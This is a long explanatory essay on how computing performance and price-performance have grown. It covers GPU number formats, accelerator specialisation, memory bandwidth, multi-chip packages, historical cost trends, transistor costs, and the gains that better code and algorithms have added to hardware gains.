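Nvidia's NVFP4 format cuts off rare extreme values, so that its 16 available values lie closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six. He expects formats well below four bits, and points out that arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store common values in less than one bit each. That would save memory, but the chip would still have to decode the values before multiplying them. Dally called the first halving "really easy" and expects the next one to be harder. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such reductions can continue, and say that mixing formats makes progress look almost twice as fast as it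 is.

The step from the H100 to the B200 shows how the sources of speed gains have changed. Speed rose fivefold, with a factor of 2 from halving the bits per number, another 2 from joining two chips, and 1.25 from everything else. Energy efficiency has risen less than speed. Dally estimates that GPUs are 5,000 times as fast as in 2012 but perform only 1,250 times as many operations per joule, so one GPU now uses about four times as much power.

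In his 2024 slides, Dally projects another factor of 10 in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and moving data with less energy. At the average pace since 2012, that gain would be used up in less than four years. If it were spread over another twelve years, the doubling time would be 3.6 years instead of 1.2. A test chip from Nvidia's laboratory suggests that the factor of 10 is realistic. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule, against 9 trillion for the H100, and both chips were made with 5 nm manufacturing processes. However, the test chip used 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and it reached that efficiency only at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range, where circuits run slowly.

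### The accelerator wall

An accelerator is a chip specialised for one kind of work. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) asked how much of accelerators' progress came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip should achieve given its manufacturing process, area, power and clock speed. They divided each chip's actual gain by the gain the model predicted. The result, which they call the chip specialisation return, measures how well the designers used the transistors they had.

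Bitcoin mining chips show the pattern most clearly. They compute one fixed function as often as possible. Between the first specialised chips and those of 2016, performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for design. The big gain from specialisation came with the first of these chips, which were already roughly a thousand times better than an ordinary processor.

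Specialised video decoders became up to 64 times as fast, but the fastest used their transistors no better than the oldest, and some used them worse. One of the best had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest. In computer games, later GPU designs produced 13 to 16 times as many frames per second as early ones, but their specialisation return was only 1.0 to 1.6. Neural networks were the exception, because researchers improved the specialisation return up to sixfold within a few years on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire. Neural networks were a new application at the time, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured.

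Design gains run out because a given calculation can be arranged in a limited number of ways. A designer can remove unneeded parts, build special circuits for particular steps, or copy a circuit so that many copies work at once. No more parts can be removed once only the essential ones remain. The most specialised circuit is a table that holds the answer to every possible input, but a table for two 32-bit numbers would need 2^64 entries, about 18 billion billion. Copying was the largest source of speed in the sixteen applications that Fuchs and Wentzlaff simulated. Each copy needs additional transistors, and copying stops helping when the remaining steps must be done in sequence, as Amdahl's law describes.

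Fuchs and Wentzlaff give manufacturing more credit than Dally, who gives it a factor of only 2.5. This is partly because Dally credits manufacturing only with the improvement in operations per watt, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit it with the additional transistors. Smaller transistors made room for tensor cores, for example. The rest of the difference is probably because neural networks were a newer application for GPUs than graphics. By 2012, GPUs had been refined for graphics for many years, but Nvidia had not designed the K20X for neural networks at all, so better design could still improve performance a lot.

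Fuchs and Wentzlaff also projected how much each kind of chip could still improve, for example by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 for frame rates in games. They assumed that 5 nm would be the last process node, but TSMC has since put N3 and N2 into production, so their projected limits are too low. Their explanation that a mature kind of accelerator improves slowly when transistors do doesn't depend on which node comes last.

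### Memory falls behind arithmetic

Arithmetic circuits can work only as fast as numbers reach them. A large network's weights are stored in memory chips separate from the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure.

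| Measure | All data-centre GPUs | Top GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, growth per year | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| Doubling time | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory bandwidth, growth per year | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Doubling time | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |

Among the top GPUs, the number of operations available for each byte of bandwidth grew 30% a year, or more than a hundredfold over eighteen years. Growth was uneven because 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 together raised arithmetic speed about tenfold. The arithmetic trend uses 32-bit speeds for earlier GPUs, so it includes the gain from switching to 16-bit numbers.

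The gap matters for language models, for example, because they write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights for each token. With a single user, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token. The H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity but can read only 3.4 trillion bytes per second, so it could perform almost 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each weight takes up one byte and needs two operations, the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3% of the time, and doubling their speed would make text generation almost no faster.

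Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so the GPU can use each weight for all of them. This raises total output but slows each user's response. Reading a prompt also wastes less, because the GPU can process all the prompt's tokens together. Peak arithmetic speed therefore overstates progress much more for some uses of AI than for others.

Distance is a large part of the difficulty. By Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number from separate memory takes 640 picojoules, while fetching it from a small memory beside the circuit takes 5 and multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. On-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking, so designers can't simply move all the memory onto the processor. Instead, they stack memory chips and place the stacks next to it. When Nvidia adopted this high-bandwidth memory in 2016, the highest memory bandwidth among its chips rose from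 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Since then, bandwidth with stacked memory has grown 27% a year, still less than half the rate for arithmetic.

### Several chips in one package

A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, and Nvidia's largest GPUs had reached that limit. For the B200, Nvidia joined two maximum-size chips with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, so software can treat them as one GPU.

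Nvidia's Vera Rubin processor of 2026 has two large computing chips and eight stacks of memory, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. TSMC expects to be able to join ten large chips and 20 memory stacks by 2028. That would leave two stacks per computing chip instead of four, so each stack would need twice the bandwidth to maintain the present bandwidth per chip.

Dan Hutcheson of the consultancy TechInsights regards this as a continuation of Moore's law, with several chips in a package replacing one. This view has some precedent, since Moore counted larger chips as part of the growth before 1975. But ten chips need ten times as much silicon as one, and joining them doesn't make any of them calculate faster or with less energy. Most of the fivefold increase comes from more hardware rather than better hardware.

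Chips in the same package exchange data faster and with less energy than chips on separate boards, so a task that spends much of its time on communication can run faster on the same amount of silicon. Building a processor from several small chips instead of one large one can also save money, because a defect ruins a smaller piece of silicon. That saving doesn't apply to packages made of chips that are already as large as possible. The gain to buyers depends on the price of the whole package, which is included in the measure of operations per dollar.

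Growth by adding chips also can't stay exponential for long. If the number of chips per package kept increasing fivefold every two years, it would reach 50 in 2030 and 250 in 2032. The largest GPUs in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data measure 815 square millimetres. At that size, 50 chips would cover more than half of a 300-millimetre wafer, and 250 would need almost three wafers.

Heat will be a problem well before that. Nvidia's B300, which also has two chips, uses up to 1,100 watts, so ten such chips in one package would use up to 5,500 watts. Stacking processors instead of placing them side by side would make cooling even harder. The materials in a package also expand by different amounts as they warm up. This mismatch grows with the length of the package, so large packages can bend and crack. Ian Cutress, an analyst at the consultancy More Than Moore, told Reuters that these problems had already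 affected Nvidia's Rubin processor and that TSMC had not directly explained how it would solve them.

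## How fast the price of computation has fallen

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have become more expensive as well as faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the GPUs' release price doubled about every 5 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit speed every 1.67. Speed per dollar, or price-performance, has therefore risen more slowly than speed. Subtracting the growth rate of price (0.138) from those of speed (0.485 and 0.415) gives the growth rates of price-performance, which correspond to a doubling roughly every 2.0 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 at 32. Records of price-performance go back to the nineteenth century, so they allow a direct test of whether its growth rate has been constant.

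### From hand calculation to the personal computer

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. He collected data on 253 computing devices, from mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80, using addition times for early machines and results from standard test programs for later ones.

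An index spliced together from such different tests could easily drift. To check it, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with the index's estimate of 410 billion.

Nordhaus then fitted a trend line that could change slope every ten years. He reports logarithmic rates, which the table converts into yearly gains and doubling times.

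| Period | Growth rate of computation per dollar | Gain per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 116 |
| 1945–55 | 0.451 | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | 0.363 | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | 0.216 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 84% | 1.1 |

If the rate had been constant after 1945, the later changes of slope would be close to zero. The change in 1985 was 0.527, more than six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Computation got cheaper in every period, but even after the war the fastest rate was more than three times the slowest. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

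A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, argues that the doubling time has kept shrinking and is now below one year. On this view, studies of recent data miss the acceleration because they cover only one technology, the GPU, and every technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. But Nordhaus's figures don't show a steady acceleration: the rate of improvement fell for three decades, more than tripled, and then fell again. A new technology may well raise it once more, but the historical data don't indicate when.

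### Slower growth after 2005

*Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017), by the research group AI Impacts, estimated that the price of 32-bit arithmetic on the most cost-effective GPUs was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Over the previous quarter-century, the price of computing had fallen tenfold about every four years. The time for performance per dollar to double had therefore risen from 1.2 years to between 3.0 and 4.8 years. A separate collection of benchmark results gave a doubling time of 3.7 years. AI Impacts saw no further slowing between 2011 and 2017.

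Katja Grace (2017), who announced the result, called it tentative. Different sources gave conflicting prices and speeds for the same hardware. Large errors in individual points matter little on a chart that covers fifteen orders of magnitude, but over a few years an error of a factor of three can hide all the progress. Nordhaus had found the same problem when he compared two sets of benchmarks on the same 30 computers. Over eleven months, one set showed improvement of 38% a year and the other 24%.

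Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later assembled a larger dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year. For the best-value GPU of each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range, which was also for the best buys. GPUs popular with AI researchers seemed to improve faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but Epoch suspected this was partly because laboratories had switched to better models.

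A single trend line can't show whether the rate changed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, fitted the same 470 GPUs with a line that could bend in 2015, and found a statistically significant slowdown. They give the rates in base-10 logarithms, as 14.2% and 8.1% a year, which understate the growth if read as ordinary percentages. Multiplying by 2.303 converts them to continuous growth rates of 0.328 and 0.188 a year, or doubling times of 2.1 years before 2015 and 3.7 years after. Part of this slowdown may come from measuring 32-bit speed, which leaves out most of what Nvidia gained after 2016 from circuits for shorter numbers.

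The same conversion shows a much sharper slowdown for ordinary processors. On average across four benchmarks, their performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005 and every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, but after that it grew so slowly that doubling would take 21 years. That last average combines very different results. Performance per dollar still doubled about every six years for running many whole-number tasks at once, while the cost of a given speed on a single scientific task rose by 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised prices. They note that the slowdown began before the pandemic, but that the pandemic and the resulting chip shortages may have made it worse. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, since the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, places it from 2010 onwards instead of in the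 middle of the decade.

### Epoch's estimate for 2023 to 2025

These studies count every model of chip once, however few people bought it. In 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that weights 24 AI chips by their sales. For each quarter, it adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides by the total amount spent on them, in 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

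To correct for precision, Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 16,000 trillion bit-operations. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so the product is the same. Halving the length of the numbers therefore doesn't count as progress if it only doubles the speed, but the correction is incomplete when speed more than doubles.

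Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the computing power a dollar buys rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second to 1.4 trillion. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means doubling every 1.7 years, but growth was very uneven. The table is calculated from Epoch's quarterly figures, and its last column gives the share of spending that went to Blackwell (the GB200 and GB300), Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time.

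| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Average price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the last quarter, when most buyers had already moved, it rose by only 2.5%. The average also partly reflects which chips customers could buy. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China under American export rules, accounted for a tenth of spending in the second quarter of 2024 and had about 35% of the H100's price-performance. Without it, growth up to that quarter would have been about 12% a year instead of 5%.

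Epoch used peak speeds from specification sheets, and actual programs run slower. Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so performance per dollar on tasks limited by memory bandwidth has probably risen by less than 49% a year. Epoch's prices cover the chip or module but not the rest of the server. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), an earlier series with similar limits, also leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch mostly assigned each chip one price for the whole period, so later discounts don't appear.

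Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners to make them. Epoch priced these chips near that cost, whereas the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This pricing inflates the average computation per dollar more than its growth rate. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter, and leaving them out lowers the average by about 6%. Some of Google's older chips were also in the 2023 figures, so the same pricing raised the starting average too. Between the first and last quarters, computation per dollar grew 46% a year for Nvidia's main chips alone and 40% a year for all chips.

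The 40% is lower than Epoch's 49% because it uses only the first and last quarters, while Epoch fitted a line through all twelve. Both figures describe the same 2.5-fold increase, which is only 1.3 doublings and came mostly from one change of generation. The confidence interval covers uncertainty in the slope of the line through these quarters, not uncertainty about whether the next generation will arrive on time or bring a similar gain. The data are good evidence that price-performance was still rising quickly in 2025, but twelve quarters are too few to tell a constant rate from a slowly falling one.

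The 2026 estimate of 49% a year does not show that growth in performance per dollar has accelerated since the earlier studies. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave 30% for leading data-centre hardware. For that figure, Epoch AI took the price of a complete eight-GPU server, divided it by eight and adjusted for inflation with a price index for the data industry. The 2026 estimate uses chip prices, consumer prices and sales weights. Because the methods differ so much, the gap between the two figures is weak evidence of a change in the technology.

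Epoch gives one longer comparison, between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and the GB300. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and performs about 200 times as many bit-operations, so it provides about 37 times as many per dollar. Over nine years, that also comes to 49% a year. This makes the recent figure look less like a fluke, but a comparison of two chips can't show whether the rate was steady, and the period includes the introduction of tensor cores, which can't be repeated.

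### Has the transistor stopped getting cheaper?

According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, which cites a chart by the consultancy International Business Strategies, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28 nm generation, and has risen since. At 3 nm, the newest process in the chart, the cost is $2.16, the same as around 2005. That figure must be for a large batch of transistors, since one chip contains billions. If the chart is right, Moore's law in its original form, which was about cost, ended in 2011.

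The claim is plausible because each new process needs more steps and more expensive machines. Cost per transistor is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon divided by the number of working transistors on it, so it rises whenever processing costs grow faster than density. Whether it rises can depend on the chip. From N5 to N3E, logic density rose by about 65%, but the density of a typical whole chip rose by only 27% because memory hardly shrank. If processing a square millimetre had become 40% more expensive, a logic transistor would cost 15% less than before, while the average transistor on the whole chip would cost 10% more.

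Prices give some evidence against the claim. Nvidia lists 15.3 billion transistors for the P100, which used a 16 nm process, and 208 billion for the GB300, which uses a much newer one. The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors for 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, or about 2.5 times as many per dollar. Both processes came after 28 nm, so if the consultancy were right, the number of transistors per dollar should have fallen. Nvidia could have absorbed higher costs by accepting a lower profit margin, but Epoch describes its current margin as relatively high. Coyle and Hampton also cite Byrne and colleagues, who measured the chip industry's output by counting transistors and found a milder slowdown after the late 2000s than official statistics show.

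Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Selling prices differ from manufacturing costs, and the price of a GPU includes memory and packaging. A manufacturing process also gets cheaper as it matures, and the P100 was an early product of its process. Still, the comparison fits a sharp slowdown better than a complete stop. A 2.5-fold gain in nine years means a doubling time of about seven years, compared with roughly two years in Moore's day.

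Even if the cost per transistor never fell again, performance per dollar could keep rising, because it is the product of two factors:

operations per dollar = operations per transistor × transistors per dollar

Between the P100 and the GB300, transistors per dollar rose 2.5-fold and bit-operations per transistor rose about 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a quarter of the gain in bit-operations per dollar came from cheaper transistors and three quarters from getting more work out of each one, mostly through the specialised circuits that Nvidia has added since 2017. If the price of transistors hadn't changed, the GB300 would still deliver about 15 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the P100. But designers can't keep multiplying the work per transistor indefinitely, so if transistors stopped getting cheaper, growth in computation per dollar would eventually slow.

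### Shortage or lost progress?

Epoch's series ends just before a sharp rise in the price of memory. In December 2025 a supplier quoted $55 million for 200 petabytes of solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory chips. A month later the quote was $96 million. One research institute ordered hardware for $6.5 million in September, but the manufacturer cancelled the order because it would have lost too much money on it. The new price was $13 million in February and $19 million three weeks later.

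For these buyers, price-performance fell by almost half in a month and by two thirds in about half a year. Prices rose because factories could not make enough chips to meet demand, not because the technology had gotten worse. Hard disks, which don't depend on the same factories, rose in price by about 10% in the same year, but their capacity grew by about 15%, so a dollar still bought slightly more storage.

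Tracking the price of an unchanged product is a simple way to tell a shortage from a loss of technical progress. If the same drive triples in price, the cause must be demand, supply or profit margins. Technical progress means that new products do more with the same amount of silicon and processing. If a new generation offered no more than the last one at the same manufacturing cost, that would be a loss of progress, even if prices fell that year.

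The rent for a computer can fall because of competition or rise because of scarcity, even when the hardware stays the same. According to AI Impacts, the price of renting one type of Amazon server fell from $1.17 to $0.62 an hour between April 2015 and October 2017. Coyle and Hampton found that cloud prices in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market. An H100 chip performs as many operations per second as it did in 2022, so if its hourly rent goes up, customers are competing for too few chips. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

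A shortage can also distort measurements of growth for years. Suppose that memory makes up a fifth of a GPU's price and becomes three times as expensive. The GPU then costs 40% more, and its price-performance drops by 29%, which cancels about ten months of growth at Epoch's rate. When memory prices return to normal, price-performance rises by 40%. Progress therefore looks too slow in a trend that ends during the shortage and too fast in one that starts during it. Even a permanent price rise of this size would lower the average growth rate over twenty years by less than 0.02, but it would lower the average over three years by 0.11, more than a quarter of the rate Epoch measured.

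## Software gains, and how they multiply hardware gains

The number of tasks a dollar of hardware can finish depends on its peak price-performance and on two factors that better software can improve:

tasks per second per dollar = (peak operations per second per dollar × share of the peak used) / operations per task

Better code uses a larger share of the hardware's peak speed, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task takes. The share used can't exceed 100%, and mathematicians have proved that many tasks need at least a certain number of operations, whatever the algorithm. Further gains from software therefore depend on how close programs already are to these limits.

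### Better code for the same calculation

In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued that silicon transistors can't get much smaller and that software, algorithms and chip architecture offer the best prospects for further speed gains. One of their examples is multiplying two matrices, each with about 4,000 rows and columns. Leiserson told MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where he works, that a simple Python program took about six hours to do this, while an optimised program took less than half a second, making it roughly 60,000 times faster.

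In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) took students through a version of the example with a total speedup of 53,292 times. Slides by FastCode (2024) list every step. Nine programs in turn perform the same 137 billion multiplications and additions on one 18-core computer with a peak speed of 836 billion operations per second.

| Program | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over previous program | Total speed-up | Share of peak used |
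|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 | 0.00075% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.0 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Calculation in blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
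| Vector instructions, chosen by the programmer | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

FastCode reports a gain of only 1.4 from blocks, apparently measured from an intermediate version not in its list. The 2.3 in the table comes from the running times.

Python is slow because an interpreter translates each statement every time it runs, and the innermost statement runs 69 billion times. Java translates the parts that run often into machine code while the program is running. A C compiler translates the whole program before it starts.

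Changing the order of the loops helps because the program then uses more of the data the processor fetches. The processor fetches 64 bytes from memory at a time, which is eight numbers here, and keeps recent ones in a small, fast memory called the cache. The matrices are stored row by row. The original program reads down the columns of one matrix, so it uses one number out of each eight and then jumps 4,096 numbers ahead. Swapping two loops makes it read along the rows and use all eight. The share of requests that miss the cache falls from 7.7% to 1.0%, and the program runs 6.5 times as fast while doing the same arithmetic.

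Calculating the result in blocks reduces memory traffic further. The simple loops access memory 16.8 million times to calculate one row of the result, which has 4,096 entries. A 64-by-64 block has as many entries but needs only about 530,000 accesses, because each number the program fetches contributes to many entries. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Programmers can make this gain only once. The last program already uses 42% of the computer's peak speed, so even perfect code would run only 2.4 times as fast. If hardware improves by 40% a year, the 53,292-fold speed-up equals 32 years of hardware progress, while the remaining factor of 2.4 equals two and a half years.

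People who multiply large matrices for work mostly have this gain already. Intel's mathematics library takes 0.41 seconds for the same task, and anyone can call it from a short program. In PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), an independent test on a laptop, plain C was 237 times as fast as plain Python, and NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, was 2,992 times as fast. The author chose a task for which Python is "completely unsuited" and expected exaggerated results. So the factor of 53,292 compares very wasteful code with very good code, and does not show how much faster the typical user's programs have become.

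Ordinary software probably has more room for improvement. Programmers for the Apple II of 1977, which had 48 kilobytes of memory, had to plan their programs around the machine. Until about 2004, later programmers could wait for a faster processor instead, and Leiserson blames this for much of the inefficiency in present software. He does not expect gains near 60,000-fold in most applications. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes future gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns. The remaining inefficiency is good evidence that progress can continue for a while after hardware slows, but it gives no reason to expect a constant rate.

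Some of the software gain also comes from using hardware improvements that chipmakers have already counted in peak speed. The peak of 836 billion operations per second includes all 18 cores and their vector circuits, but a program written for one core can use at most an eighteenth of it. Using all the cores and the vector instructions accounts for a factor of about 59 in the total speedup of 53,292. On a computer with one core and no vector circuits, the same rewriting would have made the program roughly 900 times faster. When manufacturers turned to multicore chips, old programs began to use a smaller share of the peak speed, and some of the apparent software progress since then has come from recovering that share.

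### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can speed up a program far more than better code can. Suppose you have a list of positive and negative numbers and want the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. The obvious method tries every start and end and adds up the numbers in between. For a list of n numbers, this takes on the order of n³ steps, ignoring constant factors as computer scientists usually do. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and soon found a method that takes n² steps. Michael Shamos reduced this to n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes n. It goes through the list once, keeps track of the best sum that ends at the current number, and starts over whenever that sum becomes negative.

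For an input of a million numbers, the number of steps fell from 10¹⁸ to 10⁶ in five years, a trillionfold reduction. It can't fall much further, because any method has to read every number at least once.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured such gains across the field. Earlier studies, such as Katja Grace's 2013 report on algorithmic progress in six domains, including factoring large numbers, had covered particular problems. Sherry and Thompson took 113 problems from 57 textbooks and traced their algorithms through more than 1,137 research papers. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the problem's size, n. They then compared the average yearly gain from algorithms with the average yearly gain of processors on a standard speed test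 from 1978 to 2017.

| Size of the problem (n) | Problems whose algorithms improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Better algorithms help people with a lot of data much more than people with little, because the difference between the number of steps the old and new algorithms take grows with the size of the problem, n. Cutting a search from n steps to log n makes it about 15 times as fast for a hundred items and about 4 million times as fast for a hundred million. But for the median problem, algorithms improved faster than hardware only when n was above about a trillion.

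Gains also varied widely around the median. For just under half of the problems, algorithms barely improved at any of these sizes. For 14%, the average gain was more than 1,000% a year. In these cases, the first known method took exponential time, meaning that each added item multiplied the number of steps, and a later method did not. If each item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time. Exponential hardware improvement then adds the same small number of items every year, so the size of problem people can solve grows only linearly unless someone finds an algorithm that doesn't take exponential time.

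Counting steps on paper could overstate the gains if cleverer algorithms had larger constant factors. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps in the first and last algorithms for 65% of the problems and found almost no increase in the constant factors.

The yearly averages are less informative about the rate. Kadane's problem shows an average gain of about 90% a year from 1977 to 2019, although nothing improved after 1982. For another problem, arranging data in an optimal search tree, researchers went from exponential time to n³ and then to n log n, all in 1971, and no exact method has improved on that since. Problems in the collection have had an average of only 1.44 improvements since their first algorithm. So the finding that algorithms beat hardware for 30 to 43% of problems of moderate to large size concerns total progress since each problem's first algorithm, and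 doesn't show that these algorithms are still improving.

The discovery of better algorithms has slowed. In the 1970s, researchers found better algorithms for 34% of the problems known at the time, but the share was lower in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may have reached their theoretical optimum, or that researchers may have found the easy improvements first or turned to methods that give approximate answers.

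### How many algorithms are already optimal

There is now good evidence for the theoretical explanation. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues studied lower bounds, which are proofs that any algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps. They found that about half of the problems in their collection already have an asymptotically optimal algorithm, one whose number of steps grows with n no faster than the lower bound.

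Sorting shows how to prove that an algorithm has little room left to improve. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case each comparison eliminates at most half of the orders still possible. Sorting a million items by comparison therefore takes at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 19.0 million, so no other comparison method can reduce the worst case by more than about 2.5%.

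An asymptotically optimal algorithm can still have a large constant factor, so there may be more to gain than with merge sort. Programmers can also exploit special cases, such as a list that is already nearly in order. But these gains don't grow with the size of the problem. The half of problems that have optimal algorithms is also different from the half that barely improved. Kadane's problem has an optimal algorithm and improved a trillionfold, while some problems have barely improved because every known exact method still takes exponential time.

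Accepting an approximate answer sometimes gets around that obstacle. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, and its route is guaranteed to be no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Li and colleagues surveyed 118 problems and found that, of those that are intractable to solve exactly, between a quarter and a third can be solved approximately in polynomial time. For 85 to 90% of all the problems, however, approximation was not noticeably faster than the best exact method. It is still a growing source of improvement, and has helped with about 8 to 12% of problems in each decade since the 1970s. Whether it counts as doing the same task faster depends on how much the error matters to the user.

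Matrix multiplication faces the limits on both code and algorithms. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) reports a relatively small improvement from a new theoretical method. The methods that are fastest in theory have such large constant factors that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has used them in practice. Anyone who already uses a good library must therefore rely mainly on better hardware to multiply large matrices faster.

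AI developers can also design neural networks that need fewer multiplications to reach the same accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* studied about a hundred image-recognition programs and estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the available computing power every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is equivalent to growth of 150% a year, with an interval of 40% to 700%. Nobody knows the minimum computation this task requires, so we can't tell how much room for improvement is left.

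### Old programs on new computers

A direct way to compare software with hardware is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this for satisfiability (SAT) solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT solver is given a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and must determine whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true.

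They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 Xeon computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number of formulas solved.

| | Computer of 1999 | Computer of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of software progress helped slightly more than twenty years of hardware progress. New solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. But if a formula counts as solved when any of the three solvers solves it, both combinations solve 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware for SAT, though neither has clearly mattered more.

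The software gains were also larger on newer hardware. New solvers solved 41 more formulas than old ones on the 1999 computer, but 111 more on the 2019 computer. Solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote without tricks for particular hardware show the same pattern. One uses the dominant method of the early 1990s, which tries values for the variables and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It solved six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one. Another uses the method that took over in the late 1990s, which works out why an attempt failed and adds a rule to the formula to prevent the same mistake. It solved 31 formulas on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

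The test understates hardware progress because it allowed only 512 megabytes of memory on both computers, although the new one had 128 gigabytes, and used solvers that run on a single core. It may also overstate software progress, because the formulas came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers of the newer solvers may have tuned their programs for similar ones. The results are numbers of formulas solved, which can't be converted into growth rates because a solver twice as fast won't solve twice as many.

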